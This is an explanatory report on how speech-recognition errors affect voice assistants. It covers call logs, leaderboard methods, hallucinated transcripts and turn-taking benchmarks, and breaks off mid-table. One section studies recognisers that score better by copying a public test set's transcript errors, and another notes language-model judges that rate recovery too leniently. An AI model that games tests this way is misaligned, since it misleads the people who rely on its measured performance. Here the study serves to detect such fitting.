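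This contradicts the Pittsburgh result less than it seems to, because the two studies cover different ranges of error rates. The Pittsburgh line starts at a WER of 10%, and PolyAI's average is below that. Nearly every Pittsburgh call contained several errors, while only tens of PolyAI's calls, less than 0.4% of the total, had three or more meaning-changing errors. Those are the calls that would show whether success eventually collapses. With 50 such calls and a success rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±13 points, enough to hide a serious drop.

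PolyAI's most quoted statistic, that errors explain under 1% of the variation in conversation quality, applies only to benign errors. It also describes individual calls, so it can't be compared with the bus line's R² of 0.97, which covers grouped calls and all errors.

The evidence is stronger for the extra turns than for the flat success rate, which depends on how PolyAI decides that a call has succeeded. In simulated calls, Ray and Barres found that mispronunciation lowered success by only 0.5 points but raised the share of spelling requests by 24 points and added 26 seconds.

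### What counted as success

PolyAI's *PolyScore*, the documentation for its older 0–10 rating, describes how a language model, GPT-5, reads the transcript and rates task success as poor, fair or good. The podcast seems to use this older rating, since the speakers describe a score that is lower when questions are repeated. The model has no access to the customer's systems, so it can't check whether a booking exists. PolyAI warns customers that a confident wrong answer may still get a high rating.

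That limitation matters most for critical errors, which make up half of the total. Shoulson points out that when an assistant transcribes "eight" as "three" in a phone number, nothing indicates a mistake. If the rating model reads the same live transcript, it has no sign of the error either, because the transcript shows a caller giving a number and the assistant confirming the appointment. Some of these errors are caught, for example when the system finds no account under the wrong number, and Shoulson says that such calls go quickly to a human. Calls with unnoticed errors would count as successes.

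Under the newer 1–5 rating, which PolyAI (2026) introduced in August, a handoff to a human agent is neutral for task success and never counts as "not completed". The older documentation doesn't state how handoffs were scored, but if the flat line used a similar rule, errors could send more callers to human agents without lowering the score.

There is also direct evidence that language models are lenient judges of recovery. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared scores from people and two models on the same 242 benchmark conversations. On whether the assistant still reached the caller's goal after a recognition error, the human baseline was 5% in telecom and 24% in retail, while GPT-5's scores were 32% and 46%. A judge that scored every call too high by the same amount would only raise the line, but one that did so only after recognition errors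 would also flatten it. The study did not use PolyAI's calls or its instructions to the model, and the human annotators disagreed more on this measure than on any other. In one set of retail conversations, their scores were 20%, 26% and 65%. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same in both domains.

PolyAI's evidence supports the claim that, at low error rates, a conversation with a few mishearings usually still reads as if it ended well. This is narrower than the podcast's claim. To find out whether the assistant did the task, the company would have to compare the calls with its customers' booking and account records.

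### Other logs from current assistants

Errors that look rare per utterance can affect many conversations. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* found recognition errors in 4.1% of utterances but 18.2% of dialogues in logs from an Alexa assistant for recipes and home improvement, collected between March and August 2023. Half of the errors came while the user was searching for a task, when a wrong word misdirects the whole conversation. Users for whom the system repaired errors rated the conversation 0.8 to 1 point higher, out of 5, than users for whom it did not.

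Phone job interviews provide two larger sets of live calls. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied some 70,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. When the voice assistant conducted the interview, 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the assistant had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews. Recognition errors are not a separate category in these figures. Recruiters made the hiring decisions and could listen to the recordings, so a misheard answer didn't necessarily prevent an applicant from being hired.

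In *We Read Every Negative AI Interview Review*, Jones (2026) sorted 1,072 written complaints about an interviewing assistant sold by Jones's employer, Classet. Audio problems accounted for 27.5% and dropped calls for 19%. Another 23% concerned the assistant's behaviour, including interruptions, repeated questions and transcription errors. Jones concludes that most complaints had nothing to do with AI. But the audio category includes speakerphone echo that made the assistant pick up its own voice, which a human interviewer would not mistake for the applicant's. Noise mistaken for an interruption was also the most common turn-taking failure in Pittsburgh. Jones's figures come from about 10,000 people who left a rating, out of hundreds of thousands of interviews.

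Invented words are harder to count in a log, because the transcript looks like ordinary speech. Most of the evidence comes from prepared clips. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) ran OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on audio without speech about 300,000 times, and Whisper produced words in 40.3% of the runs. In one test in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version of Whisper wrote something for all 4,421 clips without speech. The rate depends on the clips, so neither figure predicts how often this happens in calls. Live systems do receive audio without speech, as the noise-only first turns on the bus line showed. Filtering out the usual invented phrases is risky, since real callers say some of them too. About 54% of one Whisper version's invented transcripts were on a list of known phrases, but so were roughly 20% of its transcripts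 of clips with speech.

### Callers' goals, missing callers and causes

Even a repeated request in a log is ambiguous, because the analyst has to infer what the caller wanted. Some Alexa users repeated a request almost word for word because the system had misheard them, and others did so to narrow the search. A program that counts every repetition as a recognition failure would wrongly include the second group.

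Analyses often leave out people who give up early. Raux and colleagues excluded calls of fewer than six turns, because a caller needed at least six to get a bus time, and about 10% of all dialogues had no user turns. PolyAI's older score skipped calls of fewer than three turns, and PolyAI now requires more than three user turns. Its calls averaged about four, so a rule like this could exclude many of them. A survey assistant in Peru is a more extreme case. *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI* (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025) reports 2,539 direct call attempts and 131 complete interviews, and analyses the conversations of people who finished. Many of the others never picked up, but the study can't show how many hung up because the assistant misunderstood them.

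Excluding callers who hang up from the success rate can make recognition errors appear to have no effect on task success. Suppose 80 of 100 calls without errors succeed. In another 100 calls with an early error, 30 callers hang up at once and their calls are not scored, while 56 of the remaining 70 succeed. The measured success rate is then 80% in both groups, but only 56% of the callers who encountered an error got what they wanted.

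Call logs can make recognition errors look more or less harmful than they are. Shoulson gives the example of a caller driving at 70 miles an hour with loud music on, who will have both more errors and a worse call. Cases like this make errors look more harmful. His colleague Nikola Mrkšić says that callers who stay on the line through several errors tend to be the most determined to finish, which makes errors look less harmful. The log alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

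To separate them, someone has to change the system for some callers and not for others, as the Pittsburgh team did with its opening prompts. Jabarian and Henkel went further and randomly assigned applicants to a human or an AI interviewer. They kept everyone in the comparison, including people whose interviews broke down. In the AI group, 9.73% received job offers, against 8.70% in the human group. This measures the effect of the whole assistant on hiring, so it can't isolate recognition errors. A company could run the same kind of trial on its recogniser by randomly sending each call to one of two versions and checking the resulting bookings. It would count callers who hung up as failures unless their request had gone through.

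## Speech recognition scores on recorded test sets

Few developers have thousands of logged calls to study, and fewer can randomly split live callers between two recognisers. Most choose a recogniser by its published word error rate (WER) on a fixed set of recordings. The best published rates are now around 2%, while PolyAI measured 6.4% on its live English calls. Part of that gap comes from how benchmarks are built.

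### How a leaderboard arrives at one number

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, runs a widely used public ranking, the Open ASR Leaderboard. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking as of 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 recognisers. The main English ranking uses eight public test sets, none of which consists of people talking to a machine. Two contain audiobook readings (an easier and a noisier selection from LibriSpeech), one contains TED talks, and one, VoxPopuli, contains speeches in the European Parliament. The other four contain company earnings calls, financial meetings, project meetings, and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos.

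The organisers cut the recordings into chunks of at most 30 seconds and run each recogniser on them. They then normalise the texts, which includes removing fillers such as "um" and standardising numbers and spellings. They compute a WER for each of the eight sets and average the results with equal weight. Three hours of TED talks therefore count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings, and audiobooks make up at least a quarter of the score. Cohere's Transcribe led with 5.42%, and the model in tenth place had 6.05%. In a separate ranking for longer recordings, which uses partly different material, the best WER was 7.32% and Cohere's model had 9.73%.

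A recogniser that receives a complete chunk can use later words to interpret earlier ones, but a live assistant needs a transcript as soon as the caller stops. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested live recognisers on the same eight hours of audio that it uses for complete files, playing the sound in real time and scoring the first final transcript after the end of speech. The best live WER in June 2026 was 3.59%. ElevenLabs' live recogniser, Scribe v2 Realtime, had a WER of 3.64%, while Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives the company's Scribe v2 a WER of 2.2% on complete files. These are different models, but a developer who reads the complete-file figure and then installs the live version gets about two-thirds more errors.

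### The 2020 call-centre test

In 2020, the standard sources listed word error rates (WERs) as low as 2–3%. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) set out to show in *WER we are and WER we think we are* that real conversations were much harder to recognise. They ran three commercial cloud recognisers on 50 customer calls from five lines of business, such as insurance and travel booking. Two professional annotators transcribed the 2,956 utterances in these calls. For comparison, the researchers ran the same recognisers on two public sets of telephone conversations, Switchboard and CallHome.

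| Recordings | Best published WER at the time | The three commercial recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2–4% | not tested |
| Switchboard | 5% | 10.2–11.6% |
| CallHome | 9% | 15.9–18.6% |
| Avaya's call-centre calls | none | 16.5–19.2% |

The call-centre calls were barely harder than CallHome, which had been public for two decades, so the benchmarks of the time did contain something resembling real calls. But people quoted the audiobook figures and results that laboratories had produced under favourable conditions. On Switchboard and CallHome, the commercial systems made about twice as many errors as the best published systems. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons. Laboratories usually ran the recogniser on speech segments with known boundaries, whereas the commercial systems were given five-minute stretches and had to detect the speech themselves. The laboratories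 also tuned their language models on text from the same collection. The study didn't test these explanations separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Errors were most frequent in the booking calls (21–22%), which Szymański and colleagues connect with the dates, places, sums and product names in them. That matters for a booking assistant, but the calls were between people. They argue that people speak to machines in short, well-formed phrases, which should be easier to recognize. Results from the Pittsburgh bus line cast some doubt on this, since members of the public spoke in shorter turns than the lab callers but had a higher WER.

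Avaya couldn't release its recordings, so outsiders can't run today's recognisers on them. On Artificial Analysis' complete-file test, the best systems in late November 2026 had WERs between 1.7% and 2.1%. The closest figure from live calls is PolyAI's 6.4%, about three times as high, although PolyAI used model-generated reference transcripts and its recogniser may not be among the best. Recognition has clearly improved a great deal since 2020, but it is less clear how much the ratio between telephone and test error rates has changed.

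### Recognisers that fit the test

Since the test recordings are public, a developer can train a model to do well on them without making it better at recognising speech in general. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11 open recognisers. They work at Hume AI, which sells voice models and evaluations. They counted how often each model produced the benchmark's reference text in places where the recording gave no reason to.

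VoxPopuli is well suited to this because its reference transcripts contain many mistakes. One speaker audibly says "Thank you, Mr President", and the reference leaves out the thanks. The researchers found such mistakes by running four fairly accurate recognisers and marking every place where all four agreed with each other and not with the reference. This gave 1,113 suspected errors in 745 clips, or about 3% of all reference words. Human annotators had corrected some of the same clips, and 93% of the suspected errors also appeared in their corrections. (The four recognisers were themselves among the 11, so the researchers scored each of them on the errors that the other three had flagged.)

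A recogniser that follows the sound should rarely write the mistaken version. Six of the 11 recognisers wrote it in 18–30% of cases, and those six had the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. The other five had WERs of 6.5% or more and wrote it in at most 10% of cases.

| Recogniser | Panel-flagged errors copied | Human-marked errors copied | Copied on new parliamentary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
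| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Parakeet v2 | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 8% | 7% |

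People marked the errors in the second column, and the same six models are at the top, so the result does not depend on a panel of models, which might pick out errors that similar models happen to avoid. The last column comes from European Parliament speeches of June 2026, which no model could have seen in training. On these, five of the six copied fewer errors and the sixth, Phi-4, did not change. Four of the other five models copied more errors, and the study does not explain why, so the new recordings are a rough control.

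The experiments with synthetic voices are cleaner because they keep the words the same. When a generic voice read the corrected sentences, Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Granite each copied the benchmark's mistakes less than 2% of the time. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a shorter account by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird written with Hugging Face, follows the "Thank you, Mr President" clip through the same steps. Six models left out the thanks on the original recording, five on a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, one on the voice of a newly recorded parliamentary speaker, and none on a generic voice. The models can recognize the words but leave them out when the recording sounds like VoxPopuli.

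Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip also weakened the trigger, cutting copying from 30% to 6% for Cohere Transcribe and from 21% to 3% for Higgs Audio. Adding another VoxPopuli clip instead had no effect. Granite kept copying in both cases.

Lebryk and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they silenced numbers in the recordings and checked whether models transcribed them anyway. The best-scoring models recovered up to about 40% of the silenced numbers in LibriSpeech, and several did worse on newly collected recordings. However, models can sometimes guess a number from context, and on parliamentary speech only two models showed a statistically clear difference between the benchmark's voices and new ones. The second test used spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech always has "Mister", and six of the 11 models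 matched each dataset's spelling more often than random switching would explain.

If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that copies 30% of the mistakes gets a WER 0.9 points lower than one that copies none, and about 0.8 points lower than Whisper, which copies 2%. On VoxPopuli, only 0.7 points separate the two groups of models. If the other seven test sets are unaffected, the leaderboard average improves by about 0.1 points. That is enough to swap neighbours in a ranking whose first and second places were 0.05 points apart, but far too little to explain why a recogniser with a 5% WER would miss one word in five on a noisy street. LibriSpeech shows signs of the same fitting, so the total may be larger than 0.1.

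Results on other audio are consistent with this explanation. On the March leaderboard, Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen had error rates of 5.42% and 5.63%, about two points below Whisper large-v3's 7.44%. On Artificial Analysis' index, half of which comes from private recordings, their error rates are 4.6% and 4.3%, while Whisper's is 4.1% or 4.5% with two of the companies that host it. With a third host it is 10.1%, so how a company runs a model can matter more than which of these models it runs. The two rankings also use different text rules and file lengths, so fitting is only one possible reason the lead disappeared.

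How the models acquired this behaviour is unknown. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but models copied no more errors for those speakers than for the others. Most of the models that copied the most errors had trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR. This suggests that a benchmark influences a model more when the model has trained on less speech, though it is only a correlation among a handful of models. The study did not test closed commercial recognisers, so it gives no evidence about most of the systems at the top of Artificial Analysis' list.

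### Recordings that don't resemble calls

The bigger problem is probably the speech itself. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, another Hume AI study, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) ran about 40 recognisers on four private English test sets totalling about 17 hours. Three consist of short clips from online videos, chosen for the speakers' accents, their emotions or the background sound. The fourth contains recorded two-person conversations. At least three people checked each reference transcript.

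The median word error rate (WER) was 20.45% for clips with background noise, such as traffic or a restaurant crowd, and 4.84% for clips with music. Even the ten best recognisers got between one in eight and one in five words wrong in the noisy clips, compared with 2.6–4.0% in the clips with music. CrisperWhisper's WER was 7.33% with music and 57.20% with noise. Averaging the two kinds of clip would make a recogniser look acceptable for use in a café when it only works well on clips with music.

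Hume AI's announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), cites this fourfold difference under the heading that traditional benchmarks increasingly overestimate real-world performance. The difference doesn't quite show that, because both figures come from the new test set and neither comes from live calls. The noisy clips and the musical ones also contain different people saying different things, so part of the difference may not be due to the noise. For example, someone shouting over a crowd may speak less clearly than a presenter with a soundtrack. The study also doesn't report signal-to-noise ratios, which would help a developer compare the noise in its clips with the noise on a typical caller's street.

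The gap between public and private scores is smaller on average. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 5.83% on the public leaderboard and 6.72% across the four private sets, and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had 5.76% and 7.43%. For strong recognisers, the public average was too low by a point or two, and the serious losses in accuracy were in particular conditions. Among the ten best systems, WERs for speakers from countries where English is a second language, such as India and Nigeria, ranged from 6.6% to 13.0%, against 4.4–7.0% for native speakers. All ten also had WERs three to five points higher on excited or laughing speech than on angry or frightened speech. A public service will hear from all of these callers, and no benchmark average can reflect their proportions in advance.

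For *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), Artificial Analysis collected speech meant for voice assistants. The private set, AA-AgentTalk, has 469 recordings and counts for half of the company's index. Participants read prompts aloud on their own phones and laptops, covering 17 accent groups and eight speaking styles. In one sample published in the company's *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, a caller with an overdue bill gets an account number wrong and corrects it.

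The best recogniser, Scribe v2, had its lowest error rate in the index on AA-AgentTalk, with a WER of 1.6%, compared with 1.8% on parliamentary speeches and 4.1% on earnings calls. This is probably because of how the company made the recordings. The callers' slips are scripted, so participants read them at an even pace. About 70% of the recordings come from quiet indoor rooms. The recordings last 32 seconds on average and at least eight, so the set has no one-word answers such as "yes" or "Tuesday". Real callers to the bus line averaged about two words per turn.

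Artificial Analysis also weights each recording by its duration, so that many short clips don't "bias results compared to longer files". That makes sense for a transcription service, but for an assistant it has the same effect as pooling in the example of the six replies. If a recogniser got five one-second answers entirely wrong and a 45-second request entirely right, its average error rate would be 10%.

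### Errors that matter more than others

Even on perfectly representative recordings, word error rate (WER) would count a wrong "the" the same as a wrong account number. Besimple AI built Voice Code Bench to score values like account numbers separately. It has 300 recordings of people at work saying things like file paths, phone numbers, email addresses and command-line options, and annotators marked 1,482 such values in them. Hugging Face added the benchmark to its leaderboard in December 2026.

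*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two recognisers that both had a WER near 10%. Whisper large-v3 preserved 87.31% of the 1,482 values and lost 188, while Nvidia's Parakeet v3 preserved 78.81% and lost 314, two-thirds more. The gap is unlikely to be chance. Even if the values in each recording were either all preserved or all lost, which would in effect leave 300 independent observations, the gap would still be almost three times its standard error.

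Each recording contains about five values. If errors were independent, Whisper would get all five right in about half of the recordings and Parakeet in about 30%. Errors probably cluster in the harder recordings, which would raise both figures. The difference between the two recognisers would still affect an assistant that needs every value correct far more than it would affect someone reading the transcripts.

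A language model decides whether the transcript preserves a value. It gives credit if the value can be recovered, so a transcript that unambiguously spells out "dash dash dry run" scores the same as one with the symbols. Singh and colleagues found that language models were too lenient when judging recovery in whole conversations, but this question is much narrower and has a known right answer. Hugging Face has fixed the version of the judge and published the scoring code, so anyone can check its decisions. There are no figures on how often it disagrees with people.

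It is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary phone calls. File paths and command-line options are programmers' vocabulary, and a recogniser that handles them badly may handle dates adequately. But the general pattern agrees with PolyAI's logs, where about half of all recognition errors changed a value.

### What better scoring repairs

People still use WER despite this criticism because it is easy to compute and two people can get the same answer. Once someone has transcribed the recordings, scoring another recogniser takes only computing time. Every system gets the same audio, so a difference between two of them can't come from one having had easier callers, as it could in logged calls. Srivastav and colleagues publish their scripts, and outside developers have used them to add 56 models. A large difference in WER is also informative even if the test is flawed. Artificial Analysis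 lists a WER of 31.2% for Google's old Chirp recogniser and 2.6% for the newer Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, and no plausible change of recordings would reverse that order. Differences of half a point are less reliable, because a change in text rules can shift a score by itself, and Artificial Analysis changed its rules in April and again in May 2026.

Private test sets prevent the simplest kind of tuning, which is training on the test recordings. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 private sets, almost 30 hours of scripted and conversational English from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. The leaderboard publishes only averages over several sets, so that developers can't tune for a single one. But a speech researcher pointed out in the comments that both companies also sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. Hugging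 Face asked them not to sell these recordings, and concedes that similar data could still help. Partly for this reason, the leaderboard leaves the private sets out of its ranking unless users switch them on.

Keeping a test set private also makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders could find the errors in VoxPopuli because they could listen to the recordings, but only the owner of a private set can discover any similar mistakes in it.

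Correcting the reference transcripts removes the reward for copying their mistakes and lowers the measured word error rate (WER). When Artificial Analysis corrected the transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22, average WER fell by 3.5 and 5.6 points respectively, and Whisper large-v3 improved by more than that on both. Much of the reported error had come from the references, so in this respect offline scores had been too pessimistic. Lebryk and colleagues estimate that, with the original references, no recogniser could get below about 3% on VoxPopuli without copying errors. However, the recordings and the corrected transcripts are both public, so a model could fit the new transcripts too. A new tab on the Open ASR Leaderboard reports how often each model copies reference errors and switches spellings, so buyers can at least check.

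These changes do not make recordings more like live calls. The leaderboard's private sets contain read and conversational speech, and cleaning the transcript of a parliamentary speech does not change the recording. Scoring values comes closest to measuring what an assistant needs, but it covers only the transcript. Whisper's 188 lost values would do little harm if the assistant read each one back and the caller objected, but a good deal if a wrong account number belonged to someone else.

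## Experiments with cut-off, very short and self-corrected speech

Several research groups have recently built tests from speech that most leaderboard recordings lack, such as one-word answers, requests broken by a pause and sentences in which the caller changes a value halfway through. The results depend heavily on whether a system receives a complete recording or has to decide in real time when to act.

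### Why fragments are hard

A speech recogniser scores each possible wording on how well it fits the sound and how likely it is. A one-word reply has no neighbouring words to help the recogniser choose, so any context has to come from the question before it.

Suppose an assistant asks "Is Tuesday all right?" and the caller says "no" on a poor line, so that the audio fits "now" slightly better than "no", by 55 to 45. A recogniser that considers both words equally likely beforehand writes "now". If "no" were 50 times as likely as "now" after a yes-or-no question, the odds would be 45 × 50 to 55, or about 41 to 1, in favour of "no". In a simple cascade, the recogniser receives only the caller's audio. The language model has the question, but it receives the caller's answer already transcribed as "now".

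Pauses and corrections cause timing problems because the assistant may end the turn or act before the caller has finished. Ending a turn too early also creates more fragments of speech for the recogniser to transcribe.

### How long to wait

A developer who uses a fixed silence threshold can reduce cut-offs only by making replies slower. In an invented example, 18 of 100 turns contain a pause longer than 0.5 seconds, 9 a pause longer than 0.7 seconds, 4 a pause longer than 1 second and 1 a pause longer than 1.5 seconds. Once the silence reaches the threshold, the assistant needs another 0.7 seconds to produce its reply.

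| Silence threshold | Turns cut off, out of 100 | Delay before each reply | Ten-turn calls with at least one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 18 | 1.2 s | 86% |
| 0.7 s | 9 | 1.4 s | 61% |
| 1.0 s | 4 | 1.7 s | 34% |
| 1.5 s | 1 | 2.2 s | 10% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 second adds 50 seconds of waiting over the 100 turns and prevents 14 cut-offs, or about 3.6 seconds of waiting for each one prevented. Raising it to 1.5 seconds adds another 50 seconds and prevents only three more, or about 17 seconds each. If callers lose ten seconds repeating themselves after each cut-off, 1 second is the best of the four settings. If a cut-off can trigger a wrong order, a longer wait may be better. The best threshold also depends on the question, since people pause between groups of digits in a phone number but not within a one-word answer such as "yes".

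*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven systems handle timing in live sessions. They were three commercial services (GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live), three open full-duplex models (Moshi, PersonaPlex and Freeze-Omni) and a cascade with a 0.5-second threshold. The researchers streamed the same synthetic user speech to each system in real time and graded 1,519 runs. In the pause test, the user's sentence had 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle, and a system passed if it stayed silent until the user had resumed and then replied. In the turn-taking test, the reply had to begin between 0.05 seconds before and 2.5 seconds after the end of the user's last word. In two further tests, the user said something like "ok" during the answer, or interrupted it with an unrelated request.

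| System | Waited through pause | Replied on time | Kept going after "ok" | Handled interruption | All timing tests | Spoken tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 34 of 50 |
| GPT-Realtime | 87% | 93% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 35 of 50 |
| Gemini Live | 46% | 96% | 83% | 100% | 77% | 36 of 50 |
| PersonaPlex | 75% | 18% | 77% | 93% | 68% | 9 of 50 |
| Freeze-Omni | 50% | 97% | 40% | 73% | 57% | 4 of 50 |
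| Cascade | 0% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 49% | 38 of 50 |
| Moshi | 29% | 4% | 70% | 36% | 41% | 3 of 50 |

The timing total also includes a test of whether the system makes short sounds to show it is listening during a long user turn. Each test had at most 30 items per system, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

The cascade gave the most correct answers on the spoken tasks, though its lead over the commercial systems is too small to be sure of. Its timing was the second worst. A developer who compared only the answers might choose it and then find that it talks over callers. Ivry and colleagues point out the same conflict in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark with simulated callers, where the system that completed the most tasks also interrupted the most.

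The cascade failed all 30 pause items because a 0.5-second threshold always ends the turn during a 1.5-second silence. With a threshold of 1.6 seconds, it would have waited through every pause. He and colleagues allow 0.7 seconds for processing, so the cascade's replies would have started after about 2.3 seconds, inside the window for a timely reply. The timing score would have risen sharply, but callers would have waited more than two seconds for every answer.

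Network delay distorted the results in the other direction, by hiding most of GPT-Live's early starts. He and colleagues timed each system at the user's end of the connection, where GPT-Live's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. GPT-Live's server reports its own times, which let them remove the delay. By those times, GPT-Live spoke in 28 of the 30 pauses instead of 7, and in 21 of the 30 turn-taking items it started to answer before the user had finished. Its timing score fell from 86% to 56%. Callers with a faster connection might hear more of these early starts. The other two commercial services report no server times, so the size of the effect on their scores is unknown. The instructions may also have made the commercial systems more talkative, since they included correcting the user's grammar when asked. Some of what GPT-Live said in the pauses was unrequested grammar correction.

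### Very short and cut-off recordings

When an assistant ends a turn too early, the recogniser has to transcribe half a sentence. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested what seven recognisers write in such cases. Its benchmark, WildASR, is built entirely from recordings of human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The English part has 318 clips of fewer than six words, averaging 1.2 seconds, and 2,345 clips that the researchers cut off by hand mid-sentence or mid-word. The reference transcript of a cut-off clip contains only what remains audible, so a recogniser that completes the sentence makes insertion errors.

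Tay and colleagues also report a hallucination error rate, the share of clips whose transcript changes or invents meaning. Turning "no I can" into "no I can't" counts, as does inventing a sentence. They took the measure from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, in which Atwany, Waheed and colleagues argue that word error rates (WERs) often fail to reveal fabricated text.

| Recogniser | WER, clean read speech | WER, short clips | WER, cut-off clips | Meaning changed or invented, short clips | Meaning changed or invented, cut-off clips |
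|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 73.9% | 10.6% | 27.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8% | 38.7% | 38.1% | 20.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 64.4% | 15.3% | 35.4% | 10.5% |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6% | 57.2% | 12.9% | 38.5% | 10.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.2% | 39.8% | 12.2% | 21.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8% | 40.7% | 13.0% | 23.3% | 6.1% |
| Nova 2 | 6.0% | 43.2% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 7.8% |

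The WER on short clips was between 7 and 26 times the WER on clean read speech. Gemini 3 Pro tied for the lowest error rate on read speech and had the highest on short clips. However, it changed or invented meaning in fewer short clips than three of the other recognisers, so a few very long inventions may have inflated its WER. In one clip, the speaker says only "Yeah", but the transcript is a 16-word apology that the model can't listen to audio files, which gives the clip a WER of 1,600%. If the 318 clips contain about 900 words, this one transcript adds nearly two points to the pooled rate. The share of clips with changed or invented meaning is a better guide to how often a caller would have problems, and it was still between one in five and two in five.

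Cut-off clips caused fewer errors in English. Six of the seven recognisers had WERs between 10.6% and 15.3%, and between 6% and 12% of the transcripts changed or invented meaning. Invented text is hard to spot because it reads like a natural continuation. After hearing "so Putin took the", one recogniser added 16 fluent words about Putin's view of the West. Tay and colleagues give the example of an assistant that acts on "delete all" when the audible command was "delete". In the hypothetical endpointing example, a 0.5-second threshold cuts off 18 turns in 100. If the transcripts of 7% of those turns changed or invented meaning, about one turn in 80 would be affected, or roughly one ten-turn call in eight.

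Tay and colleagues also altered complete recordings of read sentences and conversations, keeping the words the same. They use "clipping" to mean distortion from excessive volume, not cutting speech off. Their "noise gap" condition is closer to the hesitant caller on a street, since it inserts three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech. The table gives word error rates for English.

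| Change to the recording | Read speech, average of seven recognisers | Read speech, median recogniser | Conversation, average of seven recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 3.6% | 19.9% |
| Echoing room | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Landline phone coding | 10.4% | 4.2% | 20.5% |
| Mobile phone coding | 5.2% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| Noise in the gaps | 6.7% | 5.5% | 87.6% |
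| Overloaded volume | 15.6% | 8.5% | 30.6% |

Several of the averages for read speech are high largely because of a single weak recogniser in each case. Nova 2's WER was 71.0% with a distant microphone and 60.4% with overloaded volume, and Qwen2-Audio's was 48.3% with landline coding. For the median recogniser, phone coding added less than one point. The noise gaps are a more serious problem, because they added only a few points to the error rate on read speech but more than quadrupled it in conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the average error rate, which Tay and colleagues count in characters for these languages, was about 140%, so the recognisers must have written a lot of text that nobody said.

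WER also varied with the speaker's age. Every recogniser had a WER of at least 18.2% for English-speaking children, compared with 0.2% to 2.9% for people over 50. In a human evaluation of WildASR samples, the average error rate was 4.7%, so most of the speech was intelligible. Tay and colleagues do not give that figure separately for the short clips.

The short-clip results may overstate the problem for assistants. The clips come from YouTube, and the recognisers were given them without the preceding question, which a well-designed assistant could supply. Some of the recognisers are also out of date; Scribe v2, for example, has since replaced Scribe V1. But there is some evidence of the same weakness in live use. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in real user conversations and found that GPT Realtime 1.5 often replied in the wrong language because it had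 misunderstood a short, noisy prompt.

Tests on ordinary speech collections would rarely reveal invented words. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes a search of several collections for two clear signs of invention: long runs of repeated text, and words where a speech detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 0.41% of clips in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos and 0.01% in one of curated read speech. The search would have missed fluent continuations like the Putin example, so the true rates are probably higher, but a developer testing on curated recordings would still see very few invented words.

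### Corrections that arrive too late

A correction does little harm if the assistant is still listening and has not yet acted. The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests for full-duplex systems, covered pauses, backchannels and interruptions. The second added multi-turn conversations with corrections, but these were scripted and involved no real tool calls against a database.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six systems tools such as flight search and ticket booking, with simulated results. Twelve speakers recorded 100 requests, mostly on built-in microphones. They worked from a description of the situation and chose their own words. A system passed only if it called exactly the expected tools with the right values.

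| System | All requests passed | Requests with a self-correction passed | Tool called before the user finished | Spoke before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
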